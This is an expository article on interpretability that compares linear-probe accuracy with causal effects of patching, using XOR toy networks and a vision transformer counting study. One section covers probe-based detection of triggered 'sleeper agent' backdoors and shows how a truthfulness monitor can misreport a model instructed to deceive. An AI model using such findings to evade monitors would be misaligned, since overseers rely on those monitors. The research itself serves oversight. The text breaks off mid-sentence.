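# Finding hidden circuits in neural networks from gaps between probe accuracy and causal effect

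## What probes and interventions measure, and how they can disagree

Linear probes and interventions are two standard tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. A linear probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a variable from the numbers inside the network, and its accuracy indicates what information those numbers hold. An intervention changes those numbers during a run, and the resulting change in the output indicates what the network depends on. The two tools often disagree about the same place in a network. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found such disagreements in an image model that counts objects, and proposed that they can expose hidden circuits, which are groups of internal parts that together carry out a multi-step computation.

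### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A unit, the smallest working part of a neural network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2024). A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. Without the nonlinear function, extra layers would add nothing, because a series of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum. An activation is the vector of numbers that a network holds at one layer and position while it processes an input.

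Most current language models, and many image models, are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which may be pieces of words or patches of an image, and keeps a running vector at each token position. This vector is the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

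h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The stream enters the layer as h and leaves it as h″. Attention (Attn) moves information between positions. Each attention head computes how much weight one position gives to the others and adds a weighted mix of their information to the stream. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. Since both steps only add, the stream at any depth equals the initial encoding of the token plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Information can therefore remain in the stream after the last component that uses it, and a probe may still detect it.

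### Probes, interventions and circuits

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs for which the value of some variable is known, saves the activation h at one layer and position, and fits weights W and a constant c so that g(Wh + c) predicts the variable. The function g is the identity for regression and converts scores into probabilities for classification. The network's weights stay fixed. Decodability is how accurately a stated kind of probe recovers a variable from an activation. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes probing performance as a function of the probe, the model and the data used for each. Measuring decodability also requires controls, because a flexible probe can memorise its labels.

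Researchers prefer linear probes because every attention head and every MLP begins by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so the next component could pick out a linearly decodable variable in a single step. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats linear decodability as a decent heuristic for what a downstream system can easily read out, but notes that researchers in both neuroscience and deep learning have questioned the assumption. Even when the heuristic holds, later components may not use the variable.

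The causal effect of an intervention is the change it produces in the model's output. Ablation removes a component, direction or connection, or replaces it with an uninformative value. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) divides a patching experiment into three passes: one on a clean input, one on a corrupted version of it, and one that repeats either of these with a single component's activation taken from the other and the rest computed normally. If the output moves towards that of the run that supplied the activation, the answer depends on something in that activation.

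An intermediate variable is a quantity, neither input nor output, that one component of a network computes and a later component uses. If a network answers (3 + 4) × 2 in two steps, first adding 3 and 4 to get 7 and then doubling it, the sum is an intermediate variable.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for a particular computation. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the network's computational graph. Its nodes are either components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, or features, which are directions and other structures in activation space that represent a concept. Its edges carry information between nodes. The word first meant only connections between features, and according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, later work extended it to whole components.

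*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes a test of one component as a search for a causal graph of depth one, from the component straight to the output, whereas circuit discovery searches for deeper graphs. A successful patch therefore shows that the component affects the output, but not through which intermediate steps.

### The four combinations

Take one variable and one place in the network, and measure both quantities there. Four results are possible.

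| | Changing the activation moves the output | Changing the activation does not move the output |
|---|---|---|
| **A probe recovers the variable** | Agreement: the variable is readable and the place matters | Mismatch: *decodable but inert* |
| **A probe does not recover the variable** | Mismatch: *causal but not decodable* | Agreement: no sign of the variable by either test |

Probe accuracy and causal effect both vary by degree, so the cell a result falls in depends on the thresholds we choose. Results in the top left cell can also mislead. An activation carries many kinds of information, so a patch that replaces all of it may change the output through something other than the variable the probe recovers.

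Brain researchers encountered this problem before language model researchers did. *Causal and anti-causal learning in pattern recognition for neuroimaging* (2015) gives two formal counterexamples to equating predictive features with causes. In the first, one brain feature drives a second, which drives a person's response. A decoder that already has the second feature gains nothing from the first, so the analysis drops a cause. In the second, an unmeasured process drives both the measured features and the response, so the features help predict the response without causing it.

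Early probing studies in language processing often assumed that a model uses the variables a probe can decode from it. Belinkov's review explains that researchers train the probe after the model and on a different task, so the probe's score doesn't show whether the model uses the variable for its own predictions. The interventions cited in the review had mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) altered a language model's activations using gradients from a probe for the grammatical number of subject and verb, and the model got better at examples that test agreement. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as parts of speech, and found that performance did not necessarily drop much when the removed property had a high probing score.

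### A network small enough to check by hand

XOR (exclusive or) is the function of two bits that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute it, and Jurafsky and Martin use it to show why networks need more than one layer. A slight variant of their example produces the mismatch in which a feature is causal but not decodable, even though the network has no hidden circuit.

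The network's initial state is two bits, (a, b). Its next layer computes u = ReLU(a + b − 1) and adds it to the state as a third number. The output is a + b − 2u. The intermediate variable u is the logical AND of a and b, since it equals 1 only when both bits are 1. The last column of the table gives the output after a patch that replaces b with the opposite bit, taken from another input, before the layer runs.

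| a | b | u | Output | Output after patching b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The patch flips the output on every input, which is as strong a causal effect as a yes-or-no output allows. A linear probe for XOR on the same state cannot succeed. Such a probe answers 1 when pa + qb + c is positive, for some weights p and q and a constant c. To be right on all four inputs it needs

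- c ≤ 0, from the input (0, 0);
- p + c > 0, from (1, 0);
- q + c > 0, from (0, 1);
- p + q + c ≤ 0, from (1, 1).

Adding the two middle conditions gives p + q + 2c > 0, but adding the first and last gives p + q + 2c ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no linear threshold gets more than three inputs right. The rule "a + b is greater than ½" gets three right, failing only on (1, 1).

Training may not find the rule that gets three of the four inputs right. If the four inputs are equally common, logistic regression, the usual method for fitting a linear classifier, learns zero weights and gives each answer a probability of one half. If the network is the same but (1, 1) makes up only one example in a hundred, the rule scores 99%, and the researcher may conclude that the state displays XOR.

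This difficulty disappears one layer later, where the state is (a, b, u). The rule "a + b − 2u is greater than ½" is right for all four inputs, and its weights are the same as the network's output weights. Setting u to zero changes the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2 and leaves the other three unchanged, which confirms that the output depends on u.

Trained models also contain readable XORs, though reading them can require larger weights. In the toy network of *Compressed Computation* (2025), reading out an XOR requires weights as large as 40/3, while reading out just one of its inputs requires weights of at most 4. A probe trained with the usual penalty on large weights will therefore tend to favour the single input.

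The mismatch is starker when a and b sit at different token positions, as they might in a transformer, and attention combines them later. At the position that holds only b, patching still flips the output every time. But if a is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of b, then b alone carries no information about XOR, and no probe at that position, however flexible, can predict it better than chance.

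The other mismatch occurs if the final layer also copies its result into an extra coordinate that no later weight multiplies. A probe can read XOR from that coordinate perfectly, but changing the coordinate doesn't affect the network's output.

The toy network also shows a limit on what a mismatch can reveal. Any state upstream of an unfinished computation affects a result that a probe may not yet be able to decode from it. For example, swapping one photograph for another changes an image model's count, but we would not expect a linear probe on the pixels to recover the number of objects. A state that is causal but not decodable therefore shows that some computation remains between that state and the output, but not which computation. Suppose a second network computes ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) from the same state (a, b) and adds them. The result is again XOR, and every probe and every patch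 at (a, b) gives the same numbers as before, but this network never computes AND. Its intermediate variables are "a without b" and "b without a", so a researcher can tell the two circuits apart only by looking at the units between (a, b) and the output.

### Probes as evidence about what a model knows or intends

These distinctions matter in practice because people use probes to judge whether a model knows something, believes a statement or plans to deceive. Decodability can be enough for detection alone. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off a harmful policy. A linear detector built from generic pairs of prompts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model is doing something dangerous, separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly. Such a filter requires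 the signal to be present but doesn't explain the mechanism.

High probe accuracy is not enough to show that a model knows something. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examined Pythia, a family of language models with saved training checkpoints, at six sizes and eight points in training. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Probes reached at least 0.990 by the first checkpoint at every size. The largest model's own answer scores started at 0.524, barely better than guessing, and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint, so the probe overstated what that model could do for most of its training. Pushing activations along the probe's direction had no effect distinguishable from chance in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. However, Xun pushed along only a single direction at a single place, and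 the models may have used the variable in some other form.

A probe can also track a behaviour while relying on parts of the activation that have relatively little effect on it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Ablating features that ranked high both in the probe's weights and in their estimated effect on the model's output flipped 13 to 27% of the True/False answers. Features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and random ones 1%. On held-out statements the gap between the first two groups shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%, and some gap was expected because the shared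 features were chosen partly for their effect on the output. However, ablating the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as ablating the shared ones, while changing fewer answers. A monitor built on that probe could therefore show a large change in the model's truthfulness when the answers had hardly changed.

The opposite error is to conclude from a probe's poor accuracy that a property is not encoded, which Barez and colleagues list among the inappropriate uses of probing. In the XOR network, a monitor trained on (a, b) to predict the output would do no better than chance, even though those two bits determine the output.

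## The counting experiment that proposed mismatches as a clue

Huang and Chang looked for mismatches in a vision transformer, a transformer whose tokens are patches of an image. Their model, ViT-B/32, has 12 layers, holds 768 numbers at each token position and divides each image into patches 32 pixels wide. It has an extra token, called CLS (for "classification"), that corresponds to no patch. Attention can move information between any two tokens, and in a standard vision transformer the final classifier uses only the CLS token. Huang and Chang fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a new task) until it counted 1 to 10 objects with 100% accuracy.

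The researchers aligned the objects in their images with the grid of patches, so they knew which tokens covered an object. They ran six activation patching experiments on spatial tokens (which represent patches) and on the CLS token, using 20 pairs of clean and corrupted images in total. They also trained linear probes at different depths to predict the count from three kinds of token, including object tokens and the CLS token.

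### Results by layer

| Token and depth | Linear probe for the count | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|
| Object tokens, middle layers | Poor | Flips the count |
| Object tokens, final layer | Above 90% | None |
| CLS token, middle layers | Passes 90% | Little |
| CLS token, last layers | High | Strong |

The object tokens are therefore causal but not decodable in the middle of the network, and decodable but inert at the end. The CLS token is decodable several layers before it has much causal effect.

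In the cases with three and four objects, patching moved the model's count only part of the way. The sample of 20 pairs is also too small to distinguish a universal effect from a common one, since a patch that works 86% of the time would succeed on all 20 about 5% of the time.

### The proposed explanation

Huang and Chang propose, as a preliminary account, that attention in the middle layers moves information from the object tokens to the CLS token, which the classifier then uses. They claim more broadly that decodability and causality are complementary, and that "their divergence can expose hidden computational circuits". They contrast these circuits, which compute an answer over several steps, with associative memory and key-value retrieval, in which a model uses a cue to look up a stored item.

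A simplified calculation shows how such a circuit could count. Suppose an image has T patches, k of which contain an object. Suppose also that by the middle layers every object token holds the same vector v, and every background token holds zeros. An attention head that gives all patches equal weight then adds this to the CLS token:

(1/T)(v + v + … + v) = (k/T)v

The sum has k terms, so the CLS token holds a quantity proportional to k, and a linear probe can recover the count. But each object token holds v whether the image has two objects or nine, so no probe on a single object token can recover the count. Replacing one object token with a background token still lowers the count by one. The intermediate variable is "this patch contains an object", and a researcher who probes only for the total will miss it.

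The calculation also depends on the background tokens, because if the head gave weight only to object tokens, the average would be v for every k and the count would be lost.

This toy circuit reproduces the result for middle-layer object tokens, but not the other two mismatches. Its object tokens never hold the total, and its CLS token affects the answer as soon as the count is readable there, so Huang and Chang's model must be doing something more.

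### What the architecture guarantees

Part of the pattern would appear in any accurate vision transformer whose classifier uses only the CLS token. Before the first layer, the CLS token is the same learned vector for every image, so patching it changes nothing, while patching all the spatial tokens is equivalent to replacing the image. After the last layer, the spatial tokens have no path to the classifier, so patching them has no effect, while patching the CLS token makes the model give its output for the other image. The causal effect must therefore move from the spatial tokens to the CLS token in the layers between.

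If Huang and Chang patched the final layer's output, the object tokens have no effect there because of the model's architecture, so the result doesn't show how the model counts. If they patched the input to that layer, the result is informative, because one more round of attention could still have used those tokens. In either case, the experiment also shows the depth at which the effect passes to the CLS token, and the probe scores along the way.

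The mismatches also do not separate multi-step computation from retrieval. Suppose a language model completes "The capital of France is" by looking up a stored fact. Before the lookup, replacing the activation for "France" with the one for "Italy" changes the answer. But we would not expect a linear probe for the capital, trained on other countries, to work on France, because the activation does not yet contain the capital's name. The activation is causal but the capital is not decodable from it, even though the model only retrieves a fact.

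### Why the middle-layer probes might fail

The count may be spread over many tokens, as in the calculation above. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that closely fits this description. They trained a small vision-language model, which takes an image and answers in text, to count up to 49 black stones on a Go board, where each stone filled one patch. They added varying numbers of white stones so that the model could not estimate the count from the total area covered by stones.

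The researchers used a linear probe to predict only whether a given token contained a black stone, then added up its answers over all 361 tokens. The total matched the true count almost perfectly, even on boards with up to 120 stones. They then blocked attention to the tokens of k randomly chosen stones. If the model adds up stones, its answer should fall by exactly k. It did so almost every time when k was three or less, and about three quarters of the time when k was five.

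This is much stronger evidence for a counting mechanism than a mismatch alone, because the prediction specifies how far the answer should move. However, the researchers calculated the sum themselves, outside the network, and did not identify the components that do it inside. Their model was also far smaller than Huang and Chang's, with a two-layer vision encoder.

Another possibility is that each middle-layer token holds the count in a form that a linear probe cannot use. Huang and Chang tried no nonlinear probe. *Pre-trained Models Can Count (Almost)* (2026) shows how much the choice of probe can matter. Its experiments averaged the patch tokens of several vision transformers not trained to count, and fed the average to a small neural network. One task was to count only the discs of one size in images that contained two sizes. In the fourth layer of a model with as many layers as Huang and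 Chang's but smaller patches, a probe with 128 hidden units was wrong by about 8 discs on average, while a probe with 1,024 hidden units was wrong by 1.8. Both probes were nonlinear, so even a failed nonlinear probe would not prove that the count is missing.

Too little training data could also lower the scores. If Huang and Chang trained their probes on the 750 images they used for fine-tuning, and each image supplied one example, they had fewer examples than the 768 dimensions of an activation. When 750 activations are linearly independent, some set of weights fits any labels, even random ones. Accuracy on the training images then doesn't show whether the count is readable, and accuracy on new images depends heavily on how the researchers regularize the probe (for example, by penalising large weights). A high score on new images would still be good evidence that the count is readable, but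 a low score may only mean that the probe had too little data to find the right weights. However, scarce data alone would not explain why probes do so much better on the same tokens in the final layer, unless the count is also easier to extract there.

### Why the final-layer probes might succeed

Object tokens might contain the count at the end because attention has copied it back to them from the CLS token. Attention runs in both directions, and Huang and Chang's own results are consistent with this explanation, since the count is readable in the CLS token by the middle layers and in the object tokens later.

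Studies of other vision transformers have found information moving this way. *FlowCut* (2025) describes the CLS token as a relay that gathers information from across the image and broadcasts it to the patches. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) measured attention in DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and found that patches began to draw disproportionately on the CLS token at layer 12, with a peak at layers 16 and 17. Neither paper studied counting, but if the same thing happens in Huang and Chang's model, the readable count in the final object tokens is a leftover copy and doesn't indicate a further step in the computation.

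A high probe score also needs to be compared with a baseline, since a count can be easy to read from simple images even if the network hasn't learned to count. In *Pre-trained Models Can Count (Almost)*, probes on vision transformers with random weights gave very accurate counts of large discs on a black background. With a disc radius of 50 pixels, the average error for one such network was about 0.07 discs, lower than for its trained version. When the discs are identical, the bright area is roughly proportional to the count, and averaging over patches preserves that information. With a radius of 5 pixels, the random network's error rose to about 12 discs.

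In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of earlier counting research. They report that a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy on simple synthetic images before the vision-language model has processed the input. To show that fine-tuning put the count into the object tokens, Huang and Chang would need to run the same probes on an untrained copy of their network and on the network as it was before fine-tuning.

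### Why the CLS token might be inert at first

Patching the CLS token in the middle layers leaves the object tokens unchanged, so later attention can write the original image's count into the CLS token again and outweigh the patch. If this happens, the early count is a real but unfinished or redundant part of the computation. Alternatively, later layers may ignore the early count altogether. A researcher could test these explanations by patching the CLS token and also blocking later attention from the spatial tokens to it. If the model uses the early count, the patch should then start to affect the answer.

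Che and colleagues found a similar handover in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much larger vision-language model, using 100 pairs of images with black dots. In the early and middle layers, patching the image tokens changed the answer. From layer 15 their influence dropped sharply, while the influence of the prompt's last token rose to a peak at layer 23. They also applied the logit lens, which passes an intermediate activation through the model's own output layer to rank the possible next words. The correct number did not rank first until layers 27 and 28.

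So at the token that gives the answer, causal effect came before readability in this model but after it in Huang and Chang's. The comparison is loose, because the logit lens uses the model's existing output weights, and a trained probe might have found the number earlier. Still, it is a reason not to treat "readable first, causal later" as a general sign of counting.

### Partial shifts and other ways to count

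The flips with three and four objects may be incomplete because some of the count information has already reached the CLS token by the patched layer, or because the background tokens hold part of it. Another possible cause is that mixing activations from two images puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, provide some evidence for the role of the background. They copied activations from an image into a simple new prompt that asked for a count, and measured the probability that the model gave the original image's count. With images divided into a 10 × 10 grid of patches, the average probability of the correct count was 0.61 for background patches and 0.42 for object patches. On a 3 × 3 grid, with little free space, the probability was slightly higher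 for object patches. An experiment that copies activations only from object tokens could therefore miss much of the signal.

The same work suggests that a model may count by keeping a running tally. Hasani and colleagues took the last k items of a source input and patched them over the first k items of a target input. If each item only signalled its own presence, the answer would not change, because the number of items stays the same. If each item holds a tally, the model should continue from the source's total and answer

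N(source) + N(target) − k

The results favoured the tally, strongly in some text settings and moderately for images. On a score with a maximum of 1, text reached 0.90 for k = 2 when the question came before the list, and images reached 0.43 when the instruction to count came first. Unlike ViT-B/32, these models process their tokens in order, which suits a tally. But Huang and Chang's measurements do not rule out that ViT-B/32's object tokens hold partial totals as well as the presence of an object.

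The depth of the handover can also vary with the number of objects. *Getting to the Point* (2026) patched image tokens in 5,184 pairs and found a gradual transition that depended on the count when models answered directly. When models pointed to the objects before counting them, the transition came at about the same layer for every count. Huang and Chang used only 20 pairs, which could hardly reveal such a difference.

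### Experiments that would test the account

Huang and Chang used only one fine-tuned checkpoint and did not isolate a circuit. The later counting studies above did not repeat their experiment or isolate a complete circuit either. Hasani and colleagues write that complete circuit discovery is still missing. Che and colleagues identified 43 of the 784 attention heads as important for counting, but called isolating a complete circuit intractable in models of that size. ViT-B/32 is far smaller, so size may be less of an obstacle there.

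The most direct test is to block the proposed path. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) did this in two-layer models that process nested brackets. Accuracy collapsed when a single attention connection to the most recent unclosed bracket was blocked, but removing the directions that probes used to read nesting depth had almost no effect. A similar test in the counting model would show whether the answer depends on attention from the object tokens to the CLS token, though tracing the whole path would also require finding the heads and MLPs involved.

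The experiments below would distinguish Huang and Chang's explanation from competing ones. Each would need several separately fine-tuned models and far more than 20 image pairs.

| Experiment | Result that would support the account | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Block attention from object tokens to the CLS token | Counting collapses | Counting survives, so the information takes another route |
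| Replace one object token with a background token in the middle layers | The count falls by exactly one | The count stays the same or changes erratically |
| Swap object tokens between images with different counts, keeping the number of object tokens fixed | The count stays the same, if each token signals only presence | The count follows the source image, so the tokens hold totals |
| Train larger, nonlinear probes on many more images | Middle-layer object tokens still do not yield the total | The total is readable, so the mismatch came from the probe |
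| Block attention that carries information from the CLS token back to object tokens | The final object tokens remain readable | Their probe score falls but the answers do not change, so they held a copy |
| Patch the CLS token in the middle layers and block later attention from spatial tokens to it | The answer follows the patch, so the early count is part of the path | The patch still has no effect, so the early count is a by-product |

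## Measuring what can be read from an internal state

Several doubts about the counting experiment were about how Huang and Chang trained and checked their probes. A probe's score depends on those choices as well as on the network, so it means little unless the reader knows what they were.

### Choosing sites, targets and splits

A researcher first chooses the sites to probe, each a single layer and token position. If inputs differ in length, it helps to define positions by their role, such as "the last token of the name". One run of the network supplies the activations for every site, so testing many sites takes little compute. However, the best of many scores is partly due to luck, so the researcher should pick the site on one set of data and report its score on another.

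Probe targets should include candidate intermediate variables as well as the answer. For a network that computes (3 + 4) × 2, the targets would be the sum, 7, and the final result, 14. If the multiplier is always 2, doubling the output of a linear probe for the sum gives a linear probe for the result, so the multiplier has to vary before the two probes' scores can differ.

The next step is to split the data by item. If the same word, person or image appears in both the training and the test data, a probe can memorise the item's label. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) holds out two topics at a time so that a probe for a model's True/False answers cannot rely on vocabulary from the training data.

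Random splits of small datasets can also push scores below chance. Suppose a dataset has ten statements about India, five true and five false, and the split puts all five true ones and three of the false ones in the training set. A probe may learn that statements about India tend to be true and then misclassify the two left for testing, which are both false. Holding out all ten statements together avoids this.

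The researcher then fits the probe on the training data, sets any penalty on large weights using separate validation data, and scores the final probe once on the test data.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The simplest baseline is to shuffle the training labels and refit the probe. Its test accuracy should fall to chance, and if it doesn't, test labels have probably leaked into training or the scoring is wrong. In *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025), probes with shuffled labels scored between 0.02% and 0.20% on a task with 1,000 classes, where chance is 0.1%. The paper treats this as evidence that its probes do not exploit spurious correlations. That conclusion is too strong, because shuffling destroys spurious correlations along with real ones, so the original probe could still be using the spurious ones.

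Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a harder test. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared. A probe can solve this control task only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks.

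| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear one could have reached much of its score by memorising words. Ranking layers by selectivity can also give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

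A control task works only if the test items also occur in training. If the split holds out every test word from training, control accuracy falls to chance for any probe, so the split already prevents this kind of memorisation.

The control must also match the shortcut that a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with early states than with late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label. A second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another, so they were detecting more than position.

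*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes selectivity because control tasks are unlike language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task. The paper proposes comparing the information in an activation with the information left after applying a chosen function to it, but Belinkov cites later work by Zhu and Rudzicz that found this criterion almost equivalent to selectivity.

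*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different objection. It replaces the classifier with a trained prompt, which reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task can only be due to the probe. If an activation makes a word easy to identify, it also makes that word's random label easy to learn.

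### Input-only baselines and untrained networks

An input-only baseline predicts the variable from the raw input, without the network. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the network computed anything. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires its probes for moral content to beat a classifier based on weighted word counts by at least 10 percentage points. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw test questions during training, sets a stricter standard. It calls for the strongest baseline classifier that a researcher can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

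Conditional probing, which Hewitt and others introduced in 2021, gives the probe both the activation and a control variable, such as the identity of the word, and measures how much the activation improves the prediction over the control variable alone.

A third baseline runs the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, to test whether training made the variable readable. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used this baseline on a network that builds molecules step by step. On 32,054 molecules, probes on the untrained network scored within 0.036 of probes on the trained network for every property. For drug-likeness, the property of most interest, the scores were 0.581 on the untrained network and 0.586 on the trained one.

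Comparing a trained network with a single random one is not enough to show what training added. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compared models of brain recordings with untrained copies, which matched or beat three of six models at classifying sleep stages. Two random copies of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115, which is larger than many of the gains that researchers attribute to training.

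If a probe reads a variable as accurately from an untrained network as from the trained one, training was not needed to make the variable readable. The trained network may still use the variable, since training can change later layers so that they use information that was already present.

### How powerful should the probe be?

A nonlinear probe can carry out the remaining steps of a computation itself. In the XOR network from the first section, a probe on the initial state (a, b) needs only one hidden unit to score 100%. It learns ReLU(a + b − 1) and combines it with a and b. The probe has then learned the network's next layer, and we could wrongly conclude from its score that the network had already computed XOR when it had not yet started. More generally, *Excess Separability* notes that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input.

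Accuracy therefore has to be stated for a particular class of probes. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict the final multiple-choice answer of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from its internal states. A linear probe reached 32% accuracy, while an attention probe, which learns how to weigh many positions in the text, reached 88%. The same attention probe trained on random labels reached only 28%, so it had not simply learned the task by itself. A researcher with only the linear probe might have concluded that the answer was absent from the internal states.

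Changing what a probe predicts can help as much as changing the probe. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether each square was empty, black or white had high error rates, but probes with a hidden layer reached an error of 1.7%. Linear probes later succeeded when researchers trained them to predict whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A piece's colour is the XOR of whether it belongs to the player about to move and which colour that player has, so both facts can be linearly readable even when the piece's colour is not.

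Researchers disagree about which class of probe to use. Belinkov describes one view that the most complex probe best estimates how much information is present, and another that researchers should report accuracy across a range of complexities. For finding the steps of a computation, a linear probe is the natural starting point, because the next component also begins with a matrix multiplication. A small nonlinear probe is then a useful check, because if it does no better, the linear score is unlikely to be an underestimate. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), a study of models for brain scans, repeats every linear probe with a network of 64 hidden units.

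### Usable information and description length

Usable information gives a precise meaning to "readable by this class of probe". For a class of probes V, an activation h and a variable z, it is

I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h)

H_V(z | h) is the lowest average value of −log₂ p(z | h) that any probe in V can achieve, where p(z | h) is the probability the probe assigns to the correct value of z. H_V(z) is the same quantity when the probe does not receive h as input.

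In the XOR network with four equally common inputs, (a, b) holds one bit of information about the output in the ordinary sense. The usable information for linear probes is zero, because logistic regression does no better than chance. After the next layer adds u = ReLU(a + b − 1), the usable information rises to one bit. Usable information can rise from layer to layer, although ordinary information about the input cannot, and such a rise suggests that the network has done part of the computation.

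Description length accounts for how hard a probe is to learn as well as how accurate it is. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine that Alice and Bob both have a set of activations but only Alice has the labels, and ask how many bits she must send to give Bob the labels. She needs fewer bits when the labels are easier to predict from the activations.

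One of their methods, the online code, needs only a standard probe. With K possible labels, Alice sends the first block of t₁ labels at a cost of log₂ K bits each. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until no labels remain:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | its activations, probe trained on earlier blocks)

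Labels take fewer bits to send when a probe can learn them from few examples than when it must memorise each item. On ELMo's first layer, a large nonlinear probe scored 97.5% on parts of speech and 91.9% on the control task, but the labels took 96 kilobits to send for the first task and 515 for the second. Sending them without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

With ELMo's initial word vectors, which ignore context, probes scored higher on the control task than on the real one (96.3% against 93.7%), so selectivity was negative. The code for the real task was still much shorter, at 173 kilobits against 302. These vectors cannot distinguish "love" the noun from "love" the verb, which limits accuracy on the real task, but the real task's regularities are easier to learn than the control task's random labels. Voita and Titov also found that code lengths were stable across ten probe designs.

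### Why networks make unused functions readable

A linear probe can read some functions from an activation just because the activation has many dimensions. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, trained a transformer on an artificial language with 32 symbols. Only 256 different sequences are possible up to the second position, while an activation has 768 dimensions. As with the 750 counting images, there are fewer inputs than dimensions, so a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even on a randomly initialised layer. Testing on held-out data doesn't rule this out if every possible input also occurs in training. The number of distinct inputs therefore matters as well as the number of examples.

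Nonlinear units have a similar effect with even two inputs. Take two bits a and b and a ReLU unit with random weights, and suppose the unit is active for some of the four inputs and zero for the others. Barring a coincidence in the weights, its values r satisfy

r(1,1) + r(0,0) ≠ r(1,0) + r(0,1)

No weighted sum of a, b and a constant has this property, so adding r to the state lets a linear probe read every function of the two bits, including XOR. In a larger network, other features add noise to such a unit, so a probe would need to average over many units.

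Belinkov describes experiments in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where some property had the same value in every example. The property could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the models' internal states.

Large language models seem to make XORs readable too. In an informal experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, a researcher took statements about the locations of cities, some negated, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. Linear probes on the activations at the final full stop recovered the XOR of "the prefix is Alice" and "the statement contains *not*" almost perfectly, though the model has no obvious use for it. The XOR stayed readable after the researcher centered the activations for negated and unnegated statements separately, by subtracting each group's average, which made the presence of "not" itself unreadable.

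The cause is still in dispute. The researcher repeated the probes on a copy of the model with shuffled weights and concluded that chance was not the explanation. Critics answered that a shuffled network also lacks the rich general features from which an accidental XOR might arise. In a separate test with random ReLU layers, XORs became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature, which suggests that redundancy matters. Other proposals are that:

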